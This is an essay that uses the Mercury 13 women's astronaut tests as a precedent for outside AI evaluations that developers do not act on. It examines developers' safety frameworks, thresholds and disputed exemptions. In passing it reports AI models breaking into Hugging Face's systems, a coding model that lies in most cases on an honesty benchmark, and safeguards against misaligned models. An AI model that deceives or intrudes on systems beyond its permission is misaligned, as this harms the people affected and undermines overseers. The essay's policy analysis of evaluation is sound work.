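# The Mercury 13 tests as a precedent for outside AI evaluations that developers do not act on

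## The women's astronaut tests and outside AI evaluation: the background

The Mercury 13 were thirteen American women pilots who in 1960 and 1961 passed the medical examinations that a clinic in New Mexico had earlier given to candidates for NASA's first group of astronauts. The clinic's founder tested the women in a private project he called the Woman in Space Program, and a friend of his paid for the tests. NASA had not asked for the results and did not act on them. It selected none of the thirteen as astronauts, and it selected no women until 1978. The name "Mercury 13" dates from 1995.

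Companies that train AI models ("developers") are now in a position similar to NASA's. People they do not employ test their models or review their safety claims, and the findings are sometimes unwelcome. The developer then decides whether to hold the model back, change it or release it as planned. In both cases, an institution has a decision to make and someone outside it has relevant evidence. When does that evidence change what the institution does?

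### From the first astronauts to the first women

NASA presented its first seven astronauts, all men, in April 1959. Two of the doctors who had helped choose them were curious how women would do. William Randolph Lovelace II, a surgeon who had developed oxygen equipment for high-altitude flight, chaired NASA's advisory committee on life science, and his foundation in Albuquerque had examined the candidates. Donald Flickinger was an Air Force brigadier general and flight surgeon. Their interest was partly practical, since the capsules were cramped and women are on average smaller and lighter than men. *The Mercury Thirteen* (Tarver, 2016) recounts that the two men met Jerrie Cobb by chance at an aviation meeting in Florida in 1959. Cobb was a 28-year-old professional pilot with sixteen years of flying and several world records. Lovelace invited her to take the astronauts' tests.

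She took them in three stages. Phase I, in February 1960, was a battery of 75 medical tests at Lovelace's clinic. That August, at a conference in Stockholm, Lovelace announced that she had passed. In September she went to Oklahoma City for Phase II, psychological and psychiatric examinations that included nine hours and forty minutes afloat in a dark, soundproof tank. Phase III, in April 1961, was two weeks of stress tests at the Navy's School of Aviation Medicine in Pensacola, Florida.

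By then Lovelace was inviting more women, most of whom he found through the Ninety-Nines, an organisation of women pilots. Jacqueline Cochran advised the project and paid the testing expenses. She held more speed, distance and altitude records than any other living pilot, and during the Second World War she had directed more than a thousand women flying for the Army Air Forces. The historian Margaret Weitekamp, in *Lovelace’s Woman in Space Program*, counts nineteen women who had taken the Phase I examinations by the end of the summer of 1961, thirteen of whom passed. Cobb gave the number as twenty-five in 1962, and Tarver repeats it, but that seems to be how many women Lovelace invited rather than how many came.

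Two of the others, Rhea Hurrle and Wally Funk, went on to Phase II. The group was preparing for tests in Pensacola, and two women had quit their jobs to go. A few days before the tests were due to start, the women received telegrams cancelling them because the Navy would not run them without a request from NASA.

Cobb flew to Washington to get the tests restored. She was joined there by Jane Hart, another of the thirteen, who was a helicopter pilot and the wife of a Michigan senator. The two wrote to President Kennedy and called on Vice President Johnson, and on 17 and 18 July 1962 a special House subcommittee chaired by Victor Anfuso of New York held hearings on how NASA chose astronauts. Hart asked the members to see that the research at least continued. Cochran, who had paid for it, testified that she saw no discrimination in the astronaut programme, and she worried that a special project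 for women could hurt the space effort. A NASA official and the astronauts John Glenn and Scott Carpenter said that women could not meet the agency's requirements, which included experience as a jet test pilot, a job then closed to women. The subcommittee was sympathetic, but nothing came of the hearings.

The Soviet Union put Valentina Tereshkova into orbit the following June. NASA continued to choose only men until 1978, when its class of 35 included its first six women. *A demographic comparison of NASA astronauts and commercial spaceflight participants* counts 73 men in the agency's first seven classes. None of the thirteen women flew for NASA. Funk reached space in 2021, aged 82, as a guest on a ten-minute Blue Origin flight. She died on 8 July 2026. According to collectSPACE's *Wally Funk, last of the 'Mercury 13' and oldest woman in space* (2026), she was the last surviving member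 of the group.

### What the popular version gets wrong

*The Mercury 13* (2007), published in The Space Review, is an irritable but mostly sound correction of the popular story that the women's tests were a secret NASA programme shut down by prejudice. It responds to coverage from May 2007, when the University of Wisconsin at Oshkosh honoured the surviving women. The university's citations described each woman as a member of a "Mercury 13 astronaut training program", and national television news gave much the same account.

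NASA had no women's astronaut programme and did not sponsor the tests. The Space Review quotes Roger Launius, a former chief historian of the agency, who found no sign that its leaders had considered women at the time and wrote that the managers of Project Mercury did not know about the tests. The tests are easily mistaken for a NASA project because Lovelace advised the agency and used examinations that his clinic had developed for it, and because NASA's administrator named Cobb a consultant in May 1961.

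The women took tests to determine whether they were fit to start astronaut training, but none of them trained. The language of the time made this less clear. Cobb called the group the First Lady Astronaut Trainees, and the Library of Congress' *The First Lady Astronaut Trainees* captions a 1960 photograph of her in a NASA test rig with the word "trains". But in the hearing record, the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Qualifications for Astronauts* (1962), Cobb lists every kind of test she had passed and then adds that the training, including time in the space flight simulators, had not been open to the women.

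The secrecy covered the women's identities more than the project, and it did not last. Lovelace told an international conference about Cobb within six months of her first tests, and newspapers reported it. The other women kept quiet. Tarver writes that their families did not know why they were travelling, and Cobb testified that she and the scientists had asked them for more than a year not to reveal who they were. Weitekamp dates the first public naming of all thirteen to a 1963 article in *Life* magazine, but Cobb had already read the names, ages and flying hours of the eleven absent women into the hearing record the summer before.

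The thirteen women were not a team. The clinic saw them one at a time or in pairs. Cobb told the House Committee on Science and Astronautics that the twelve who followed her had never met as a group and that none of them knew who all the others were. Ten of the thirteen finally gathered in 1994.

These corrections change what the episode is a precedent for. A well-connected outsider produced evidence that NASA had not requested and announced it publicly. Congress held two days of hearings, but NASA did not change its decision. This is less dramatic than an agency suppressing the results of tests it had commissioned, and probably more common.

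### Who tests AI models from outside

An AI developer tests its new model before release and publishes the results in a document called a system card. In an outside evaluation, another organization tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims.

Several kinds of organisation do this work. The best-known nonprofit is METR, which studies how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. It was early to the field. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* records that OpenAI shared GPT-4 and Anthropic shared Claude 2 with METR in the first half of 2023, when neither company had promised to do so routinely. Governments have their own testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Commercial firms sell "red teaming", in which specialists attack a model to find out what they can get it to do. University researchers publish papers, mostly about models already in use.

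Some outside evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others test whether it deceives its users or treats some groups of people worse than others. Another kind of evaluation resembles an audit, in which a reviewer checks whether a company's internal evidence supports its claims. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, started a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote such audits.

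An outside evaluator's access and influence depend on whether the test happens before or after release. Before release, the evaluator has only the access the developer grants, but the developer can still decide not to release the model. After release, anyone with an account can test the model, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can download it and examine its internals. By then, though, a finding can at most lead to a repair or a withdrawal. The argument for testing after release is broader coverage. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, the speaker praises the companies' internal teams but points out that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and that the teams probably lack fluent speakers of some of them. A position paper with nearly the same title, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes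 standard forms for reporting flaws and agreed rules for the researchers who look for them.

Developers normally decide whether to release their own systems. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that he had learned at OpenAI that companies were working out the norms on their own, with "no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". Governments have since begun to press harder for this, but companies still have most of the expertise, as an August article in Fortune (2026) observed in arguing for a bill to build up independent verification.

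*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that the burden of proof should lie with developers, but that the current arrangement lets them carry on until an outsider demonstrates that a particular system is dangerous. The essay also quotes the British institute's caution that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, so a model that passes them has not been shown to be safe. This is a serious objection, and a similar problem arose at NASA. Lovelace's results were a reason to admit women as astronauts, whereas an AI evaluator's warning is a reason not to release a system. In both cases the outsider has to prove the case for change, and the institution's existing plan goes ahead if nobody acts.

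### Who reports what

The best figures on how evaluation work is divided between developers and outsiders come from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 183 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties and 13 entirely from developers. In the other 18, a developer tested its own models alongside its rivals'. The researchers scored the reporting from zero to three on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. A zero meant that the source reported no evaluation of the subject, a one that it mentioned an evaluation vaguely, a two that it gave concrete results but little about the method, and a three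 that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result properly.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.72. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.62.

That gap is real, but the comparison somewhat favors the outside evaluators. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, while the third-party average seems to cover only evaluations that someone carried out. The third-party papers had also passed peer review, which tends to filter out vague ones. Even so, the difference in volume is hard to dispute. For OpenAI's models alone, the study counted 263 outside evaluations of sensitive content and 103 of bias.

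Developers have also been reporting less. Their average score on environmental impact was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Part of that fall could come from differences in which companies released models each quarter, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta scored the full three points on bias for OPT and its first two Llama models, but no more than one for any Llama model since. It did keep up its reporting on environmental impact.

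Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what pay. About 12% of developers' reports contained any information on that subject, and third parties added almost nothing.

The interviews that Reuel and colleagues held with people at for-profit and nonprofit developers may be more useful than the scores for understanding what makes a developer act. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations of this kind tend to happen when they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The interviews were few and anonymous, and the researchers did not present them as representative. The scores measure how fully someone reported an evaluation, so a score of three does not show whether the developer changed the model afterwards. They also exclude the joint testing that METR and the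 British institute do with developers for dangers such as biological weapons, in which outside findings have the best chance of arriving before release.

People who argue for outside checks on AI usually cite precedents in which such checks became established. *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* uses meatpacking and aviation, the August article in Fortune uses the financial audit, and the position paper on flaw reporting uses software security. Those histories help us imagine a working system. In the case of the women's tests, good outside evidence reached the right people but did not lead them to act, so we can ask what was missing. More evidence of the same kind would probably not have helped. Cobb had passed all three phases, and NASA gave her the same answer as the twelve women who had passed only one or two.

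## Find the rule that governs the decision

NASA had not excluded Cobb over her fitness, so her test results did not change its answer. At the time of the 1962 hearings, NASA was choosing a second group of astronauts to fly the two-man Gemini capsules, and it expected some of them to go on to Apollo, the moon programme. George Low, who directed NASA's spacecraft and flight missions, gave the House Committee on Science and Astronautics six requirements for applicants and his reasons for them.

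| Requirement | Low's reason |
|---|---|
| US citizenship | Flight experience was a national asset, and NASA wanted to keep it for citizens. |
| Age under 35 at selection | Younger astronauts could fly for longer, and Apollo would run to the end of the decade. A still lower limit would leave too few people with enough experience. |
| Height of 6 feet or less, and excellent physical condition | Taller astronauts would complicate the design of the cockpit and the way out of it. |
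| A degree in engineering or in the physical or biological sciences | Astronauts had to work with the engineers, understand the spacecraft and absorb further training. |
| Experience as a jet test pilot, either in experimental flight testing for the military, industry or NASA, or through a military test pilot school | No existing job came closer to flying a spacecraft. |
| A recommendation from the applicant's present organisation | NASA got an appraisal of the applicant and, for military pilots, the service's consent to release them. |

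Low spent the most time on the fifth requirement, test pilot experience. He said test pilots made quick decisions at high personal risk and were used to machines that changed between flights, as each spacecraft did. The military services also gave test work only to their better pilots, so some of NASA's selection was already done. He called the six requirements the minimum for now and said NASA would review them as it learned more.

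More than 250 people had applied by the 1 June deadline, and 63 met the requirements. NASA cut these to 32 during June, and they were having their medical examinations when Low testified. NASA planned to choose between five and ten of them by the autumn.

NASA checked qualifications on paper first and medically examined only the people who had them. The women began with the medical examinations, so they had good results from a stage that NASA would not have let them reach.

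### A requirement that named no sex

Low said that NASA had not designed its requirements to exclude anyone. In 1959 the agency had considered only military men, but civilians could now apply, and about half a dozen women did. None met all the requirements. Low thought none was a jet test pilot. Several also lacked the required education, one was too old, and one, he believed, was not an American citizen.

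The fifth requirement excluded women because the Air Force and the Navy ran the only schools for jet test pilots and had no women pilots to send to them. Aircraft companies also employed test pilots, but most of these had graduated from the same schools. NASA later told the subcommittee that about 125 civilians in the country could qualify, 65 of whom already worked for NASA or the Federal Aviation Agency. The only woman test pilot Low knew of was Cochran, who had held a pilot's licence since 1932 and so was presumably well past the age limit.

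Jessica Weis, a Republican member from New York, called this built-in discrimination, though she accepted that nobody had intended it. Low replied that he knew of no roadblocks in civilian test flying and that women had not gone into it in large numbers. That was a weak answer, given where the companies found their pilots. Glenn was more candid, saying that men fought the wars and flew the aeroplanes, then came back and helped to test new ones, and that the absence of women was "a fact of our social order".

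The requirement was not a pretext, though, since it was more than a year old when Cobb took her first test. Gamble, one of the planners, recalls its origin in *Personal Recollections of the Selection of the First Seven Astronauts*. The first draft, in early December 1958, invited submarine crews, polar explorers, mountain climbers and deep-sea divers as well as pilots, because nobody had yet decided whether an astronaut would fly the capsule or just ride in it. On 15 December NASA decided that astronauts would be able to take control. The next day the planners gave top preference to test pilots, but they still planned an open competition that civilians could enter.

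President Eisenhower refused a public search. According to *Personal Recollections*, the public failure of the first Vanguard satellite had humiliated him, and he wanted to show the astronauts to the world only after NASA had chosen them. The search therefore became secret and military. Over the Christmas holidays, the planners turned their preference for jet test pilots into a requirement. They wanted jet pilots because they were used to pressure suits, strong acceleration and crowded cockpits, and test pilots because the astronauts would help to develop the spacecraft. Medical results from Albuquerque had no bearing on these requirements.

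The biographies in the hearing record show that NASA's age and degree requirements would also have excluded most of the thirteen women, though most accounts of the episode discuss only the test pilot requirement. Candidates had to be under 35, and by July 1962 four of the women were over 35 and three were exactly 35. Among the other six, only Sara Gorelick clearly had the right kind of degree, in mathematics, physics and chemistry. (The entries for Funk and Gene Nora Stumbough mention a degree but no subject.) If NASA had dropped only the test pilot requirement, perhaps only one of the thirteen would have been eligible. Twelve would have been young enough under the earlier age limit of 40, which NASA had lowered that spring with Apollo in mind.

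### The argument over equivalence

Cobb asked NASA to accept other experience in place of the requirement, not to abolish it, and the case of one witness at the hearing gave her a precedent.

Glenn had no degree when NASA selected him. James Fulton, a Pennsylvania Republican who took the women's side, told Glenn that he would have failed the 1962 requirements. Glenn answered that the original rule had called for an engineering degree or its equivalent, and that NASA had judged his service schools and experience more than equivalent. Carpenter also lacked a degree until May 1962, when his university awarded him one after he had orbited the Earth.

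Gamble remembers the rule differently. He writes that the planners deliberately left out "or equivalent" because they had hundreds of personnel records to go through and wanted a quick way to rule each man in or out. An editor's note to the memoir adds that the Navy's coded records wrongly showed Carpenter with a degree. He was three credits short, having skipped his final examination in heat transfer. But Low, whose memory was fresher, recalled in 1962 that the rule had said a degree or the equivalent. The disagreement matters little for Cobb's argument, because either the rule allowed exceptions or NASA made them when men it wanted turned out not to qualify. The planners also raised the age limit from 35 to 39 within weeks, when they found too few of the best men below it.

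Cobb based her case on flying hours. The women averaged 4,500, compared with 2,500 for the average man among the 63 eligible applicants. She argued that nobody flew for thousands of hours without meeting emergencies that called for instant reactions, and that pilots who could not cope with them would not have lived so long. Test flying might teach this faster, but it was not the only way to learn it.

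Low disagreed, saying that other pilots got into trouble now and then, but test pilots did so constantly and had repeatedly shown that they could handle it. He pointed to Glenn's flight, in which the automatic controls had failed and Glenn had calmly flown the capsule by hand. Carpenter said that a swimmer could not qualify for a backstroke race by swimming twice the distance in a crawl. Glenn thought that no number of hours in light planes or transports would produce the emergencies of an ordinary year of test flying. If anything, he said, NASA should perhaps ask for test pilots with doctorates.

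NASA had the stronger argument on the substance. Low was asking for a particular kind of experience, and Cobb was offering many hours of a different kind. The women's hours were also less impressive than they sounded. The twelve women with recorded hours averaged about 4,500, but four with 8,000 or more raised the average, and five had fewer than 2,000, which is less than the typical man. Very few of the hours were in jets. The Lovelace clinic's 1960 report on Cobb lists about five hours of jet time out of 7,000, and AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, counts only two of the women with any jet experience. The average eligible man had 1,500 hours in jets. Glenn's substitute for a degree was also much closer to what it replaced, since he had served in the Navy's fighter design branch and run projects on new aircraft.

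NASA's case still had weaknesses. Carpenter had only 400 hours in jets when he made the backstroke comparison, and some of the 63 eligible men had fewer than 500, so jet time alone was not decisive. Cochran thought it natural to start with test pilots, but she told the subcommittee that in her personal opinion the requirement was not reasonable. Glenn granted that other people could be trained for the work. Everything the three men had said about qualifications was opinion, as Cobb wrote in a statement after the hearing.

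Cobb had proposed that NASA put some pilots without test experience through its space flight simulators and compare their results with the astronauts'. A simulator cannot reproduce real danger, but it can present the kind of emergency that Low was talking about. A report from the Martin Company, which had simulated space flights for NASA, gave the idea some support. The company had reportedly found that women learned the rendezvous controls faster than male test pilots did, though Cobb's account was second-hand and gave no figures. She had not shown that her experience was equivalent to test piloting, and NASA gave her no way to do so because it did not take up her proposal.

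### Weighed and outweighed, or never weighed

Low also saw "no need to broaden out the available pool" of pilots, an argument that would have defeated Cobb even if she had matched the astronauts in a simulator. He expected NASA to need no more than 40 or 50 space pilots at any one time over the next five to ten years, and the test flying community already had plenty of good ones. The centrifuges and vacuum chambers were heavily booked, and a women's programme would draw money and staff away from the moon landing. By Low's account, even when the Navy inquired about the Pensacola tests, it asked only whether NASA required women candidates, and NASA said that it did not.

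This was a good reason if the goal was to reach the moon by 1970, and no evidence of the women's fitness could rebut it.

The NASA witnesses hardly disputed the medical results. Glenn agreed women could pass the same tests as men, though he also compared the clinic's examinations to a football team's physical, and Carpenter thought women in general could handle the pace of the work. They could agree freely because their agreement had no consequences. An outsider whose findings are readily accepted but not acted on should suspect that the decision depends on something else.

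The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer will delay a new model if it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. Its initial estimate is 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98. An outside test then produces a result that is twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The developer doubles the odds to 4 to 98, or about 3.9%, and releases the model. If the result had been four times as likely from a dangerous model, the odds would have been 8 to 98, or about 7.5%, and the developer would have delayed. The result changes the decision only if it is more than about 2.6 times as likely from a dangerous model. Suppose instead that the developer delays only models that reach a certain level of skill at hacking, and the outside test was for deception. The test result will not delay the release, even if it is four thousand times as likely from a dangerous model.

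In the first case, the developer weighed the weaker finding and it was not enough, so the evaluator can bring more evidence. A second result of the same strength, if independent of the first, would also raise the chance to 7.5%. The evaluator can also dispute the developer's starting estimate, since a developer that began at 1% would reach only 3.9% after the stronger result and would go ahead. Neither approach would help in the hacking case, where the evaluator has to test what the rule covers or persuade the developer to change it.

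The two cases look the same from the outside because the developer releases the model either way. They also looked the same in 1962. The women spent much of their campaign trying to get the remaining twelve through the rest of the tests, which would have helped if NASA had been weighing their fitness and found the evidence slightly insufficient. Cobb's request for equivalence addressed the actual obstacle and was the stronger part of her case, although she lost the argument.

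### Safety frameworks as decision rules

An AI developer's closest equivalent to Low's list is its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised to set risk thresholds and to act when a model crossed them.

Some of these thresholds describe what a model can do. The levels in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, include "High" and "Critical". On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the level required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

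Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the research threshold as the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. xAI has the most exact rule of the four. It will not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark.

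The developer largely decides whether an outside finding counts towards a threshold. OpenAI decided that Astra was at the Critical level, and Anthropic made its own determination in November. Outside results can inform such judgments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, praises OpenAI for strong external testing and Anthropic for committing itself to third-party audits. But none of these companies has given an outsider the power to make the final decision.

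It can also be hard to find out who has that power. The index's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can override it. The staff who carry out such reviews can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team still existed. Cobb at least knew that NASA's requirements were her problem and that Low could explain them.

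The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, the highest grade any company received. OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and each reviewer chose their own weights, so the grades deserve less attention than the specific complaints. Reviewers said that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework, so an evaluator of their models has no written rule to test against.

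A written rule is only useful if the developer applies it as written, and the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, alleges that several developers have not done so. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the group's cases and its account of the companies' replies.

xAI's is the simplest. A week after publishing its limit of 50% on MASK, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. There is something to this, since people do not go to a coding tool for honest conversation. But Gallagher points out that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself, and an exemption that surfaces after a model has exceeded the limit is hard to tell from ignoring the limit. This was the kind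 of threshold that critics ask for, with a number that an outsider could check. The number did not help, because xAI also decided which models it covered.

The dispute with OpenAI is about wording. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. Midas argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. Even on OpenAI's reading, it is hard to see what evidence an outsider could bring to trigger a safeguard that depends on an ability the developer cannot reliably measure.

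Google's case is a dispute over whether existing evaluations covered an updated model. That same month Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gemini 3 Pro is the ordinary model, not the earlier version of Deep Think. Midas asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests and found the model safe to launch. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on it all along. But Google's promise concerned any material increase in performance, so naming the underlying model does not really answer the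 question.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a second, thinner framework to satisfy a California law, so anyone testing its models now has to work out which document applies to a finding. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

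Karnofsky's remark suggests that a strict rule can bias the evidence. When crossing a threshold means stopping work, the people who measure the model have a reason to find that it is below the threshold. A looser rule might produce more honest measurements, but they would have less effect.

Developers keep changing their rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new versions of its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in the same month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra was approaching the Critical level. Such changes do not always weaken the safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring added a significant computing overhead of about 20%.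 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and the early evidence on Astra as the two reasons for its concern about growing risks, and presents the stronger safeguards as a guide to the pace of its work. In that instance, the evidence related to an existing threshold and OpenAI acted, but the evidence on Astra came from the company's own assessment.

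NASA also changed its rules for its own reasons. It raised the age limit when it ran short of men and lowered it again for Apollo. An evaluator should therefore note which version of a framework is in force and, before testing starts, ask the developer to put in writing what result would cross a threshold, since even a refusal to answer is useful information.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof in 1962 differed from the one in AI evaluations. NASA kept Cobb out of the programme while her suitability was in doubt, but a developer can release an AI model while its safety is in doubt. If NASA was wrong about the women, it lost some able astronauts and perhaps the chance to send the first woman into space, but it put nobody in more danger. If a developer is wrong to dismiss a warning, people who had no say in the decision may be harmed.

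NASA's attachment to a fixed requirement looks obstructive in a story about excluded pilots, but critics now want roughly that kind of requirement for AI developers. Cobb, an outsider, asked NASA to treat existing evidence as equivalent to what its rule called for. Google made the same kind of argument as a developer in its reply about Deep Think, but it could approve the substitution itself.

Developers can answer that delay also harms people, and that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Low made a similar argument when he told the subcommittee that he would worry about any step that delayed the moon landing "by even 1 day". The argument has some force against pausing for months while rivals continue, but much less against fixing a flaw before release or explaining why a finding does not matter.

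OpenAI has proposed moving the burden of proof to developers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If safety cases became the rule, an evaluator would only have to show that one necessary step in the developer's argument failed, not that the model was dangerous, much as one missing qualification was enough to stop Cobb.

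## Choose a test and say what a pass proves

The women's medical results could not have satisfied NASA's requirement that astronauts be jet test pilots. Cobb, Hart and later writers still had to decide what those results proved. Hart told the subcommittee that the clinic had found twelve of the women "qualified for space travel". Glenn thought the women had shown that they were healthy. The record mostly supports Glenn, although it gives no medical reason for turning the women away.

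### What the doctors in Albuquerque looked for

Nobody had flown in space when Lovelace's clinic drew up its examinations, so the doctors could not know which weaknesses would matter there and looked for as many as they could. *Space Medicine in Project Mercury* (Link, 1965), a history published by NASA, describes the week of tests the male candidates went through. The week began with questions about each man's health, family and flying, followed by a physical examination, hours of eye tests and a long list of blood and urine analyses.

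| Test | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ice water in the ears | To upset the organs of balance and time how long the dizziness lasted |
| Tilt table | To check that the body's reflexes kept blood pressure steady when its position changed |
| Chest X-rays with the lungs full and then empty | To find air-filled blisters on the lungs |
| Moving X-rays of the heart | To find early hardening of the arteries |
| Electric pulse in the arm | To time a nerve signal between the elbow and the wrist |
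| Drink of slightly radioactive water | To calculate the body's total water from how far the dose was diluted |
| Radiation counter at Los Alamos | To measure the body's natural radioactive potassium and estimate how much of its weight was lean tissue |
| Breathing pure oxygen | To see how quickly nitrogen left the lungs, and so how efficiently they worked |
| Stationary bicycle | To estimate general fitness and the capacity of the heart and lungs |

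People now argue about the figures from the bicycle test. The candidate started at a load of about 50 watts, and the staff raised it towards 200 while measuring heart rate, blood pressure and breathing every minute. They stopped when the candidate's heart rate reached 180 beats a minute or the candidate showed signs of overload. The score was the candidate's oxygen use at the highest load, because muscles need oxygen to keep working. The score fell slightly short of a maximum, since a fit young person's heart can beat faster than 180. The clinic rated each result against standard values for the candidate's age, height and weight.

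At the end of the week, a board of flight surgeons and a physiologist judged each candidate overall. A pass therefore meant that experienced doctors had found nothing seriously wrong, and it did not correspond to any particular score.

*A forgotten moment in physiology* (Ryan, Loeppky and Kilgore, 2009) reports that the women took the same examinations as the men, plus a gynaecological one. Kilgore had been one of the clinic's ear, nose and throat doctors. Using NASA's own tests was sensible. Cochran explained that the doctors wanted to compare the women's results with the men's, which a new set of tests would not have allowed.

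### Who took the later tests

Only Cobb, Hurrle and Funk went on to Phase II, which began with two days of interviews and written tests, including an intelligence test, inkblots and a long personality questionnaire. Each woman then floated in a tank of water at body temperature, in a dark room with steel walls eight inches thick, while the staff recorded every sound. Most people eventually hallucinate in these conditions. Cobb reported that she did not, though she had "sneaked" a couple of naps. Jay Shurley, the psychiatrist in charge, was studying isolation itself as well as assessing the women. He concluded that all three had coped significantly better than his "normal" controls and had much to recommend them as astronaut candidates.

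Only Cobb took Phase III. The Navy's schedule, printed by the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, lists seven days of tests between 15 and 23 May 1961, although Cobb's biography in the same volume dates them to April. Cobb ran on a treadmill, wore a full pressure suit in an altitude chamber and spent time in a slowly rotating room. She used a device called the Dilbert Dunker to practise escaping from a ditched aircraft. She also flew through aerobatic manoeuvres with eighteen needles in her scalp to record her brain waves.

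The men had gone from Albuquerque to an Air Force laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, for a different set of stress tests. These included two hours at 130 degrees Fahrenheit, an hour in a pressure suit at a simulated 65,000 feet and a panel of twelve signals that each required a different response. The clinic had recommended that Cobb go there too, but she testified that the Air Force cancelled the tests. Cobb passed three phases of testing, but only the first was the same as the men's.

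### Thirteen out of how many?

Nineteen is probably the best count of the women who took Phase I, because it comes from Ryan and colleagues, one of whom had worked at the clinic and another with the physiologist who ran its exercise tests. Weitekamp also gives nineteen, though a photograph caption on her own page says Cobb took the tests "along with 24 other women". Cobb's own count was twenty-five. Hart said twenty-four, which may be Cobb's figure without Cobb herself, and Cochran recalled twenty candidates after Cobb.

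The number of women tested matters because people use it to compare the women with the men. Ryan and colleagues compare thirteen passes out of nineteen women (68%) with eighteen out of thirty-two men (56%), and on those figures the women did better. With twenty-five women tested, thirteen passes would be 52%. A press release about the paper, reprinted by Cowing (2013) in *Women Have Always Had The Right Stuff*, presents the 68% and 56% as the shares who passed "with no medical reservations".

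However, the men's 56% almost certainly comes from a later stage. NASA's *Project Mercury Overview* reports that the Albuquerque clinic found only one of the thirty-two men to have a problem serious enough to keep him out of the next round, a pass rate of 97%. NASA's *65 Years Ago* adds that he failed a blood test. The other thirty-one went to Dayton for a second week of tests, and the doctors recommended eighteen of them "without medical reservations" only after that week. The men's 56% therefore covers two rounds of testing, while the women's 68% covers one.

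This does not show that the men were healthier. They were active military test pilots whose medical records NASA's doctors had already reviewed, and according to a Senate report on Project Mercury, nobody expected any of them to fail. The women had been screened less. The clinic may also have held them to a stricter standard, if it passed only women about whom it had no reservations but sent on every man without a disqualifying problem. Even if 68% and 56% measured the same thing, the groups were so small that the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the 12-point difference.

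The clinic's successor, Lovelace Biomedical, says in *Aviation Medicine and NASA* that women passed at about the same rate as men. That summary is fair only if one accepts the mismatched figures.

### One woman beside thirty-one men

The hearing record contains a table from the clinic that compares the thirty-one men who passed in Albuquerque, the seven whom NASA selected and one woman, clearly Cobb. The table gives thirteen physical measurements for her, and nine are lower than any of the men's, but most of the nine reflect her size. She weighed less than the lightest man, and she had less blood, less body water and smaller lungs.

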